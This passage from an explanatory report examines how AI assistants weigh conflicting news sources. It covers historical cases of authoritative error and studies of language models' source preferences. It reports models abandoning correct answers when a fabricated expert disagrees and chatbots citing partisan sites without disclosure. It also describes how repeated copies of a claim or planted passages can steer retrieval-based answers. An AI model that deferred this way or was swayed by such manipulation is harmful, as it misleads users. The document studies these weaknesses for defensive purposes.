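Later evidence mostly contradicted the claim about an airstrike. Human Rights Watch (2023) studied photographs, videos and satellite images and concluded in November that an apparent rocket of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use had hit the hospital grounds. It could not determine who had launched it and called for further investigation. The research group Forensic Architecture disputes Israel's account of a misfired rocket, The New Arab reports. The death toll is also uncertain. The ministry reported 471 deaths, while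 US intelligence estimated the toll at the low end of 100 to 300, according to VOA.

Switching to Israel's version would have introduced other errors. Israel's military widely shared a video as evidence of a failed Palestinian rocket. According to Middle East Eye, the *Times* found that the video showed a missile launched from Israel, which exploded at least 3.2 km from the hospital.

The *Times* changed its headline after Israel disputed the claim. In an editors' note on 23 October, it wrote that the top of its website had reflected the dispute within two hours. Stoll (2023) calls that untrue in an opinion piece, *New York Times Editors' Note on Gaza Hospital Coverage*.

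In the first hour, an assistant would have had almost no independent evidence to weigh. A simple rule would have worked about as well as careful analysis: when a government at war accuses its enemy, the assistant attributes the accusation to that government and doesn't state it as fact. A designer can write that rule into a fixed ranking. The drawback is that the assistant will be slow to confirm accusations that are true.

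### The BBC's edit of a speech

In October 2024 the BBC programme *Panorama* made a mistake that anyone could have checked. It joined two passages that Donald Trump had spoken more than 50 minutes apart in his speech on 6 January 2021, before his supporters attacked the US Capitol. The edit made him appear to tell the crowd that he would walk with them to the Capitol and that they would fight.

Full recordings and transcripts of the speech had been public for almost four years. The BBC apologised in November 2025, after a newspaper published a leaked internal memo about the edit. Trump sued the following month, although the BBC denied defaming him.

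An assistant that relied on the BBC's high standing would have repeated the altered quotation for a year, while one that looked up the transcript would have found the gap immediately. When the original record is available, there's little reason to rank the outlets that describe it. A ranking can also include this rule by putting original documents above reports about them.

### Medical authorities in 2020

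Scientific authorities made several mistakes early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of about 96,000 patients that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths from Covid-19. Within days, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused its own trial of the drug. The study's data came from a small company called Surgisphere, which would not let independent auditors see them. Three of the four authors retracted the study on 4 June.

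A reader without medical training could have noticed that the study attributed more Covid-19 deaths to Australian hospitals than Australia had officially recorded by the same date. Software could have made that comparison on the day of publication. The discrepancy was a good reason to withhold trust until somebody had checked the data, though it did not prove fraud, since a mislabelled hospital could also have caused it.

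A retracted study loses its authority but can still be cited. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 845 citations that needed fixing because the cited paper had been retracted. Editors had deleted 54.9% and added a warning to 12.2%, but the other 32.9% were still uncorrected at the time of data collection. An assistant should therefore check a paper's current status rather than rely on the reputation of the journal or the page that cites it.

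On 28 March 2020, WHO wrongly announced on social media, as a "fact", that Covid-19 was not airborne. Eleven days earlier, researchers had published an experiment in which the virus survived in airborne particles for three hours. The experiment did not show that people caught the disease that way, so the evidence supported describing airborne spread as possible but unproven. WHO acknowledged the possibility in July, after 239 scientists urged it to, but its public guidance did not clearly accept infection through inhaled particles until 2021.

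The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is still an open question. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. At that point nobody had found an animal source for the virus or direct evidence of a laboratory accident. The scientists may turn out to be right, but they were more certain than the evidence justified. In 2021 the journal published fuller details of one signatory's links to research in Wuhan, where the pandemic began. An assistant could have reported that most experts favoured a natural origin without treating the alternative as refuted.

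### Reddit and the Boston Marathon bombing

Somebody with authority was wrong in all these cases, so a system that learned only from such cases would trust dissenters far too much. For every dissenter who was right, as Knight Ridder was, many others have been forgotten because they were wrong.

On 15 April 2013, two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon. Three days later, the FBI released photographs of two suspects. Reddit users decided one of them resembled Sunil Tripathi, a university student who had been missing for a month. That night, people on Twitter claimed police had named him over their radio, and some journalists repeated it. By the next morning, the authorities had identified two other men. Tripathi had nothing to do with the attack, and his family received a lot of abuse while still searching for him.

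A ranking that put the police first would have given the right answer, that they had not named a suspect. Good evidence weighting would also have counted against the rumour, because a resemblance in a blurred photograph is weak evidence and there was no recording of the supposed radio message. A system that counted each of the thousands of posts as a separate witness would have identified an innocent man as the suspect.

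### Whether the errors follow a pattern

If errors follow a pattern, an assistant could learn when to doubt a source it normally trusts. Scott Alexander's *Bounded Distrust* (2022) argues that biased sources follow unwritten rules about which falsehoods they will publish. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at a stadium, with live footage. Alexander thinks the liberal should believe the report, because Fox may slant a story but does not invent shootings, which would cause a much bigger scandal.

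Outlets slant stories, and a careful reader can often tell. Alexander describes a *Washington Post* article that would lead most readers to conclude that Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx were friends. Its evidence that Lincoln "was regularly reading" Marx was that he had read a newspaper that published Marx. Few people scrutinised the article, but every major institution scrutinised the 2020 US election. A conservative who distrusts the *Post* can therefore still believe its report that nobody rigged the election.

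Several of the cases fit this account. Explosions did occur in Przewodów and at the hospital in Gaza, Iraq did try to buy the tubes, and Trump did say both passages. The outlets were wrong about who fired a missile, what the tubes were for, or how the two passages fit together. An assistant could learn to trust an outlet more when it reports an event than when it explains the event's cause.

Two of the medical cases fit poorly with Alexander's view that experts may suppress unwelcome research but are much less likely to assert a clear, specific falsehood. He suggests checking whether experts have stated a claim explicitly. WHO did so when it denied that Covid-19 was airborne, so his test would have made an assistant more confident in the error. The Surgisphere study went further and presented specific results from data that nobody could verify.

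AP's alert shows a more general weakness in Alexander's rules. They concern what a source would dare to distort, and AP made an honest mistake. Fear of scandal gives a news agency a reason to check its facts, but it doesn't limit what the agency can get wrong when the checking fails.

Even a genuine warning sign produces many false alarms. Suppose 2% of reports are wrong, and 80% of the wrong reports rely on anonymous officials, compared with 10% of the right ones. Among 1,000 reports, this sign would mark 16 wrong ones and 98 right ones, so about six in seven marked reports would be right. Knight Ridder's accurate stories on Iraq would have been marked too. The sign is a good reason to look for a second source or tell the user who made the claim, but not to reject the report.

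A system would have to learn such signs from a large archive of ordinary reports, both right and wrong, rather than from a dozen scandals. Even then, the signs might stop working. Alexander recalls that when Soviet officials called a harvest "good" rather than "glorious", experienced listeners understood that it had been terrible. Software could learn that too, but officials could change their wording once they noticed. In a reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that reading a source's implicit rules is a vital skill, but he calls it difficult and "often an anti-inductive skill", meaning that a pattern tends to stop working once people rely on it.

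### What each method could have concluded at the time

The comparison below assumes a simple fixed ranking that puts governments, leading outlets and leading journals first. For evidence weighting, it assumes a competent reader who had found the relevant pages and used only what was public at the time.

| Case and moment | Fixed ranking | Evidence weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, an hour after AP's alert | Russian missiles hit Poland, or no answer because governments disagree | Nobody has confirmed who fired, and the debris resembles a missile that Ukraine uses |
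| Iraq's tubes, 8 September 2002 | Iraq is buying parts for a nuclear bomb | US officials say so, without independent confirmation |
| Iraq's tubes, mid-January 2003 | The same, unless UN inspectors rank above Washington | The claim is doubtful, because the inspectors dispute it |
| Al-Ahli hospital, first hour | An Israeli airstrike killed 500 people | An explosion killed many people, and the cause and number are unconfirmed |
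| Trump's speech, October 2024 | The quotation as the BBC broadcast it | Two separate passages, according to the transcript |
| Surgisphere study, 22 May 2020 | Hydroxychloroquine is linked to more deaths | The Australian figures can't be right, so the study needs checking |
| Airborne spread, 28 March 2020 | Covid-19 is not airborne | Airborne spread is possible but unproven |
| Origin of the virus, February 2020 | The virus has a natural origin | Most experts favour a natural origin, but nobody has established it |
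| Boston, night of 18 April 2013 | Police have not named a suspect | The same, unless the system mistakes repeated posts for independent reports |

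## Which sources language models already prefer

Language models already have source preferences, which are measurable tendencies to favour a claim or document because of the source named on it. These preferences can make a model's answers depart from the method its designer chose, whether that is a fixed ranking or evidence weighting.

### An experiment with invented sources

A model's answer to a question about the BBC draws on everything it has learned about the BBC, so *Whose Facts Win?* uses invented facts and invented sources. The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a budget, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that disagreed on one point. They attributed the tables to made-up newspapers, government agencies such as the civil registry of a fictional town, social media accounts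 such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals with common American names.

Each of 13 models then answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. All 13 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They asked every question with and without source names and took the difference:

source preference = probability of an answer with source names − probability of the same answer without them

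Suppose a model gives "1987" a probability of 55% when neither table names a source, and 70% when the table with "1987" comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a preference for the agency of 15 percentage points on this question, and removes any tendency to pick "1987" unrelated to the source. The researchers also showed the tables in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

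All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall preferred government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so both popularity and standing influenced them.

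In another version of the test, the models could reply that the question had no answer. That was the right reply when the tables named no sources, since nothing else showed which table was correct. Eight of the 13 models gave that reply a probability below 10%, and adding source names changed that probability little for most models.

Asking a model which sources are credible is a poor substitute for such tests. When the researchers asked, the models' stated preferences pointed the same way as their behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and the opposite way in 38. Yang and Menczer (2025) had models score the credibility of news outlets one at a time, but such scores may not predict which outlet a model will follow when two conflict.

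### Why repetition reversed the order

The preference for government sources did not survive repetition. The researchers set one government table against social media sources in three arrangements and measured how far each one moved the models towards the social media answer:

| Social media side | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
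| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media answer. In the third, they kept favouring the government's.

The models responded much more to a second copy of a table than to a second source, although only the second source adds evidence. Naming a second source without adding another copy of the table moved them by about 6 points, while repeating the table under the same source's name moved them by 30. Doing both moved them by only about 4 points more than repeating the table alone.

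The models were probably responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. When two users share one table, the second user adds only a few words to the heading and the disputed detail still appears once, but when the table is repeated, the detail appears twice. Models learn from ordinary writing, where a phrase that has already appeared twice is quite likely to appear again.

An assistant with this weakness could rank the city's website first and still repeat the spectator's figure of 50 injured in the stand collapse if it retrieved both the spectator's post and a copy of it. Anyone who wants to change an answer can exploit this by publishing the same claim on several pages.

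Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original order. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave without repetition. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, while the tests used government agencies and social media users, so the copy had to apply what it learned to new kinds of source.

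The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. It reduced the effect of repeating a social media table by 78.3%. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for government tables over unattributed ones.

These results come from a single small model, and the method preserves whatever ranking a model starts with, even if it is a bad one. The method could also teach a model to ignore real agreement, since two witnesses who saw the same thing will often report the same figure. A designer could instead delete exact copies of pages before the model reads them, but most copied news changes a few words, and deleting every page that agrees with another would also remove independent reports.

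### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Real outlets have reputations, including political ones. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, collected 1,340 pairs of news stories from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one story from the left and one from the right. The stories and their labels came from AllSides, a website that groups US news coverage by political leaning. Five models answered questions that either story could answer and cited the stories they used. The researchers then calculated an index:

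citation index = (citations of left-leaning stories − citations of right-leaning stories) ÷ total × 100

A score of 0 means an even split, and 100 means the model cited only left-leaning stories. The five models all skewed left, but not hugely, with scores between 4.97 and 10.64. GPT-4o's score of 9.15 means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning story and 45 to the right-leaning one. Six conventional search methods, which rate stories only by relevance, were closer to an even split on the same stories, with scores from −2.84 to 1.64.

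When Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names, most of the skew disappeared. When they swapped the names, so that the right-leaning story appeared under the left-leaning outlet's name, the skew nearly reversed. The models were therefore responding mainly to the names. This fits another of the team's tests, in which GPT-4o identified an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time but from a story's text only 63.6% of the time. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

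Hiding the names would reduce the skew, but Dai and colleagues advise against it. The name also helps a model tell an established newspaper from a site that invents its stories.

The team tried two instructions instead. In the first, they asked the model for answers and citations that were unbiased and "free from reliance on stereotypes". In the second, they asked it to analyse each story for political bias before following the same request. The skew to the left grew in nearly every case.

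Dai and colleagues did not test why the instructions increased the lean to the left. The differences between the original, nameless and swapped versions stayed about the same, which suggests that the instructions added to the lean without changing the influence of the names. The wording of the instructions may be the cause, since warnings about stereotypes are probably more common in left-leaning writing. An instruction to cite both stories equally often would be a cleaner test.

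Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found much the same with twelve models and a different task. For each of 3,855 events, they gave each model three stories, one each from the left, the centre and the right, and asked it to choose one. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which stories the models chose, and they often chose right-leaning stories that carried left-leaning or centrist names. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

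Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for. In another of the team's tests, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest of several Amazon sellers 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when asked to prioritise price. It may therefore work better to tell an assistant to prefer first-hand records than to tell it to ignore an outlet's reputation.

Some of the models' preferences varied sensibly by subject. Given otherwise equivalent papers, the models chose the one attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. A ranking with one score per journal could not capture this distinction, which a careful reader would also make.

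Nobody has shown exactly where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared near it often but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. These counts don't separate praise from criticism, so models may still learn outlets' reputations from what people write about them. Two of the twelve models started from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and ended up with markedly different preferences, so later training also matters.

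### Answers attributed to experts

A model may also defer to an unnamed authority. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes/no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered, for example that nine domain experts had all answered "no". The researchers assigned these answers at random, so the supposed experts were right about half the time.

On their own, the models correctly answered 88% to 90% of one set of questions about a passage they were given. When a wrong answer was attributed to nine experts, the models followed it 36.5% of the time. They followed the same wrong answer 16% of the time when it was attributed to nine other AI models, and about as often when it was attributed to nine friends.

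In a second experiment, one human and one AI model disagreed. The tested models rarely changed their answers, but when they did on the reading questions, they moved towards the human 91% of the time if the human was an expert and 40% of the time if the human was only a friend.

Some deference is reasonable here. Agreement among nine real experts would normally be strong evidence, and the models had no way to know that these answers were random. But the models could have checked the passage, and the experts existed only as a line of text, which a web page could include just as easily.

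The effect varies a lot among newer models. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), published in November, counts how often models changed their answers when an expert disagreed:

| Model | Trials | Right answer changed to wrong | Wrong answer changed to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,986 | 292 | 73 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 1,984 | 395 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 250 | 28 | 6 |
| Grok-4.5 | 250 | 16 | 4 |
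| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 226 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 249 | 3 | 4 |

Claude-Sonnet-4 gave up a right answer in about 20% of trials, GPT-5.6-terra in 11% and Claude-Opus-4.8 in 1%. Some imbalance between the last two columns is expected, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Still, the expert's disagreement made all these models except Claude-Opus-4.8 less accurate overall.

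### Newer models and worse products

Most of the models in these studies are old. Dai and colleagues used models from 2024, the newest models Khan and colleagues tested are from 2025, and the 13 in *Whose Facts Win?* are of similar age. None of these three studies supports a conclusion about the strongest models of late 2026.

The best evidence on newer models concerns shopping, hotels and research papers rather than news. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, search the web and choose items for 4,822 requests. The team compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results, to separate the effect of the source from the quality of what it offered. Every model still favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten of the twelve favoured Booking.com, while half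 avoided Expedia, which offers a similar service.

The team then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. In cases where a model chose only one of the two, the typical model took the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. The figure was 2% when the sites were swapped and 19% when both sites were neutral.

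Changing only a product's shop label changed how often models chose it. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a favoured shop than when it appeared to come from a disfavoured one. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, the difference was 38.5 points.

Song and colleagues also showed one way such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from a pair of invented shops. During training, one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when the two products were equally good, the models still chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. No preference developed when each shop had the better product half the time. This balanced training also removed an existing preference for Amazon, which the models chose over its rivals 54% to 63% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards.

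The models had learned a true pattern and then applied it where it didn't help. The same could happen with news. If official figures were right in most of a model's training examples, the model could learn to favour official figures even when the evidence it was given contradicted them.

Missing information made the preference stronger. When a page did not give a price, some models assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both pages reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested this way. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices had almost no effect. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap did reduce the preference, but only by replacing one assumption with another.

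These results apply only partly to news, because booking a hotel is different from assessing a disputed death toll. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so the results give no reason to expect source preferences to fade on their own.

### What assistants cite in real use

Experiments show how a model behaves with pages that researchers have chosen. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from real conversations with twelve AI search models between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. These are the results for each company's models, as a percentage of their news citations:

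| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3 | 31.9 | 28.5 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Centrist outlets | 85.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2 | 92.2 | 89.7 |

OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few news sources, with Reuters receiving 22.8% of their news citations and AP 12.2%. An error by either agency, such as AP's alert about the missile in Poland, would therefore reach a large share of the models' news answers.

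Yang counts an outlet as left-leaning if registered Democrats shared its links on Twitter much more than registered Republicans did, so the political labels describe an outlet's readers and not necessarily its reporting. The quality scores come from the merged list by Lin and colleagues.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between which answer users preferred and the leaning or quality of the outlets it cited. Users preferred longer answers. *Search Arena* (2025), which describes the same collection of conversations, reports that users favoured answers with more citations but were slightly less likely to favour those that cited Wikipedia. A company that switched to worse sources would probably not find out from its users' ratings.

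ChatGPT relies far more on official sources than on local news when answering local questions in the United Kingdom. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports on a study by Searchable, a search-marketing firm that specialises in AI answers. The firm asked five AI services 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of the questions and local news for 0.9%. Wales Online was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most.

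There is reason for some caution about the 0.9% figure. The same article reports that ChatGPT cites local newspapers at a rate of 21.2% on local questions, compared with 18.8% for national ones, and does not explain how this fits with the 0.9%. Searchable also sells services to organisations that want AI systems to mention them, so it benefits when publishers worry about being left out.

A council's website is the best place to find out when a road will close or what councillors voted for, but a much worse place to learn whether the council ignored complaints about the road. The same applies to police websites, which appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime. An assistant that read only the city's page about the stand collapse would miss the newspaper's higher figure.

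Citation counts also reflect which pages a company can use. According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, one study found no BBC citations in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of responses. *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. Google owns both Gemini and AI Overviews, so a company-wide opinion of the BBC can't easily explain the gap between them. OpenAI responded that it partners with British publishers and respects publishers' choices. If the BBC had blocked OpenAI's crawler, the lack of BBC citations would not be evidence of how ChatGPT ranks its journalism.

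### Political bias or a guide to reliability

Models that cite left-leaning outlets more often than right-leaning ones may be politically biased, or they may be following real differences in accuracy. The size of the skew isn't enough to tell which. Under the track record argument, a model with nothing else to go on should side with the more accurate group in every conflict, even if it is only slightly more accurate. For example, if one group of outlets were right 95% of the time on yes/no questions and another 90%, with independent errors, the first would be right in 68% of their disagreements. But if both groups were equally accurate, even a slight preference would be unjustified.

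Reliability could explain much of the pattern in Yang's data, where 90% or more of the news citations went to outlets with high quality scores. But Yang did not have the lists of pages the models chose from. Many of the questions were about technology, sport or entertainment, and right-leaning political sites may have published little on those subjects.

That explanation is weaker for the skew that Dai and colleagues found. Both stories in each pair could answer the question, so the model often had no conflict to resolve and could have cited both. Still, it might be reasonable to cite the outlet with the better record, and the team did not check the stories for errors.

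One way to test a language model's source preferences for political bias is to compare outlets that have similar reliability ratings but different politics. Dolan (2025), in *Wikipedia’s news sources show a moderate liberal leaning*, describes research that took this approach with the news outlets Wikipedia cites and found a liberal leaning that persisted after accounting for factual reliability. A similar result for a language model would suggest political bias but wouldn't prove it, because the people who rate reliability may share that leaning.

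In another test, Khan and colleagues described news outlets by their age and found that models often responded differently to "K years old" and "established in year Y". The two phrases give the same information, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the different responses. They also found that GPT-4.1-Nano favoured AP's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on X. Some extra caution could be justified there, because a handle might be easier to fake.

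The most direct test would use claims on which outlets of different political leanings disagreed and which later evidence settled. Researchers could show a model the original reports with the outlets' names attached, removed and swapped, and count how often the names moved it toward the right answer and how often toward the wrong one. If the names helped equally often whichever side was right, the preference would be tracking accuracy. If they helped mostly when the left-leaning outlet was right and did harm when the right-leaning outlet was right, researchers could compare the errors the preference prevented with those it caused to see whether it was worth having. The events would have to be more recent than the model's training data, since otherwise it might remember how each dispute ended.

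## Whether models can judge evidence well enough to do without a ranking

An assistant can do without a ranking only if it can tell strong evidence from weak. Models from 2024 were poor at this. Chatbots from 2026 reject most plain falsehoods, but they often fail to notice when a publisher hides which side it is on.

### What persuaded models in 2024

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examines which features of a web page make a model more likely to accept its claims. The researchers had GPT-4 write contentious yes/no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real pages on both sides. A model then read one passage arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", and had to pick an answer. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and calculated its win rate, the percentage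 of pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. They did this with five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

To find out what caused a passage to win, the researchers edited passages and reran the contests. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone made no difference or made it less persuasive. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised its win rate substantially. Among unedited passages, those that closely matched the question won more often with every model except GPT-4.

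Someone could therefore win these contests without adding any evidence. Adding references made little difference to the models' answers, but this counts against the models less than it seems to. A language model wrote the edits, so the added references were not a sign that anyone had done research, and a careful reader might have ignored them too. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment shows what influenced the models' answers but not how often they were right.

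The researchers also left out the web addresses and dates, which a person would normally use. Of two passages about whether Florida panthers are close to extinction, one described falling numbers and the other a later recovery. A reader who knew when each page came out could easily have resolved that conflict.

### Whether credibility ratings improve the answers

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy with and without ratings of the sources. They began with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had ruled true or false, turned each into a yes/no question and collected the top ten Google results. For 611 of the claims, GPT-4 found at least one page in favour and one against. One such claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The results included the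 BBC on one side and Iran's Mehr News Agency on the other.

Three small models from 2024 then answered each question from the five most relevant passages. The ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and the team tried them in three places:

- **As a filter.** The software removed low-rated sources before it chose the passages.
- **In the search score.** The software added each source's rating to the relevance of its passages, as in the formula for the stand collapse, with a weight of 0.8.
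- **In front of the model.** The model saw a description of each source next to its passage.

These are the percentages of the 611 questions that each model got right:

| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Ratings as a filter | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Ratings in the search score | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Ratings in front of the model | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
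| Answering "no" every time | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

The filter changed almost nothing, and adding the ratings to the search score made every model perform worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that a highly rated source often doesn't contain the passage that settles the question. Ratings helped only when the model could read them alongside the evidence, which is how the moderate form of evidence weighting would use them.

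The help was small, though, at between 5 and 14 extra correct answers out of 611, and chance could explain some of that. The test also favored the ratings, because Media Bias/Fact Check marks sites down for failed fact checks and the test's correct answers also came from fact-checkers.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because most of the claims were false and a program that answered "no" without reading anything would have beaten the models in nearly every test. The models were not simply guessing, though. The program would get every true claim wrong, so on a second measure, which gives true and false claims equal weight, it would score about 44 out of 100, while the models scored between 68 and 73 when they saw the ratings. The article credits the ratings with a 10-point gain for Llama on this measure, but its table shows a gain of two or three points when the instructions are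 otherwise the same.

Asking Llama to explain its reasoning before it answered raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 77.6% without any ratings, which is more than the ratings achieved. The same request made the other two models less accurate. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The comparison between the three uses of ratings may be more relevant to those models, because a model can't reason about a passage that the search software never gave it.

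People also found the task hard. Four researchers who tried 20 of the claims were right about half the time, with or without the ratings, and often answered "unsure".

### Estimating reliability automatically

No rater covers every website, so Ge and colleagues also had software write a background check on each site that lacked a rating. It gathered ten of the site's headlines and its Wikipedia summary, and ran 42 Google searches on questions such as who published the site and whether it had spread misinformation. A language model condensed the results into a description. A model that used these background checks to sort sites into high, medium and low credibility agreed with experts' labels 70% of the time.

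Showing the models even these rough checks raised Llama's accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 73.2% for the experts' ratings alone, and barely changed the other two models' accuracy. But when the software used the checks as a filter, Llama's accuracy fell to 67.1%, below its score with no ratings. If a check wrongly rates a site as unreliable, a filter removes the site's passage, whereas a model that is shown the rating can still read the passage and use its evidence.

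A model can also rely too much on a faulty check of a source's reliability. One question was whether the British government's deficit had fallen under the Conservatives. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact had data showing that it had. The software wrongly rated Tax Research UK, a site critical of the government, as highly reliable, and the model relied on that site and answered incorrectly.

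*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives reliability more influence on the search score by multiplying each passage's relevance by a term for its source. In the made-up scores for the stand collapse, adding authority with a weight of 0.2 gave the spectator's post 0.92 and the city's page 1.02. Multiplying relevance by authority instead would spread the scores much further apart, giving the city 0.82, the newspaper 0.60 and the spectator 0.09.

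Multiplying a passage's relevance score by a score for its source's record is a good defence against passages planted to mislead a search system, the kind the paper tests. An attacker can match the wording of a likely question almost perfectly but can't easily give a new site a good record. But multiplying the scores would also keep nearly every unknown eyewitness out of the model's input.

As well as choosing the right answer, an assistant should be less confident when the evidence for it is weak. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model gave more correct answers by using unreliable evidence, but its confidence did not reflect how unreliable that evidence was. An assistant with this fault might report the best available figure for the number of people injured but sound much too certain of it.

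### State propaganda

More recent tests use commercial chatbots that search the live web. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

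In mid-July the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery.

NPR also compared outright failures and found that the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. This test was lenient on the search engines, since one accurate link among several false ones was enough to pass.

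The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that questions like these are rare and that some of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

Some of the chatbots' answers weighed evidence well. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It had traced the claim to its source and noticed that the source had an interest in the matter.

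But the experiment can't show how much of the success came from judgement. NewsGuard had already published a fact-check of every story, and a chatbot that finds a correction has much less to work out. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who studies digital persuasion, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That could explain why Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. The sites may have misled it, or those stories may have had little other coverage.

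All the questions were also in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked about it in Chinese. If a government controls most of what people publish in a language, an assistant that weighs only pages in that language will favour that government.

Earlier audits suggest that chatbots have improved, although the headline figures seem to show the opposite. NewsGuard (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But they had also declined to answer 31% of prompts in 2024 and answered every one in 2025, so the share on which they correctly rejected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. Chatbots became both more useful to people who asked about false claims and more likely to mislead them.

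### Partisan sites posing as local news

Chatbots did much worse in a test that NewsGuard's analysts published in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts asked seven chatbots about elections, using prompts that involved twelve partisan sites made to look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one answer told the reader that a site it cited was partisan.

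| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

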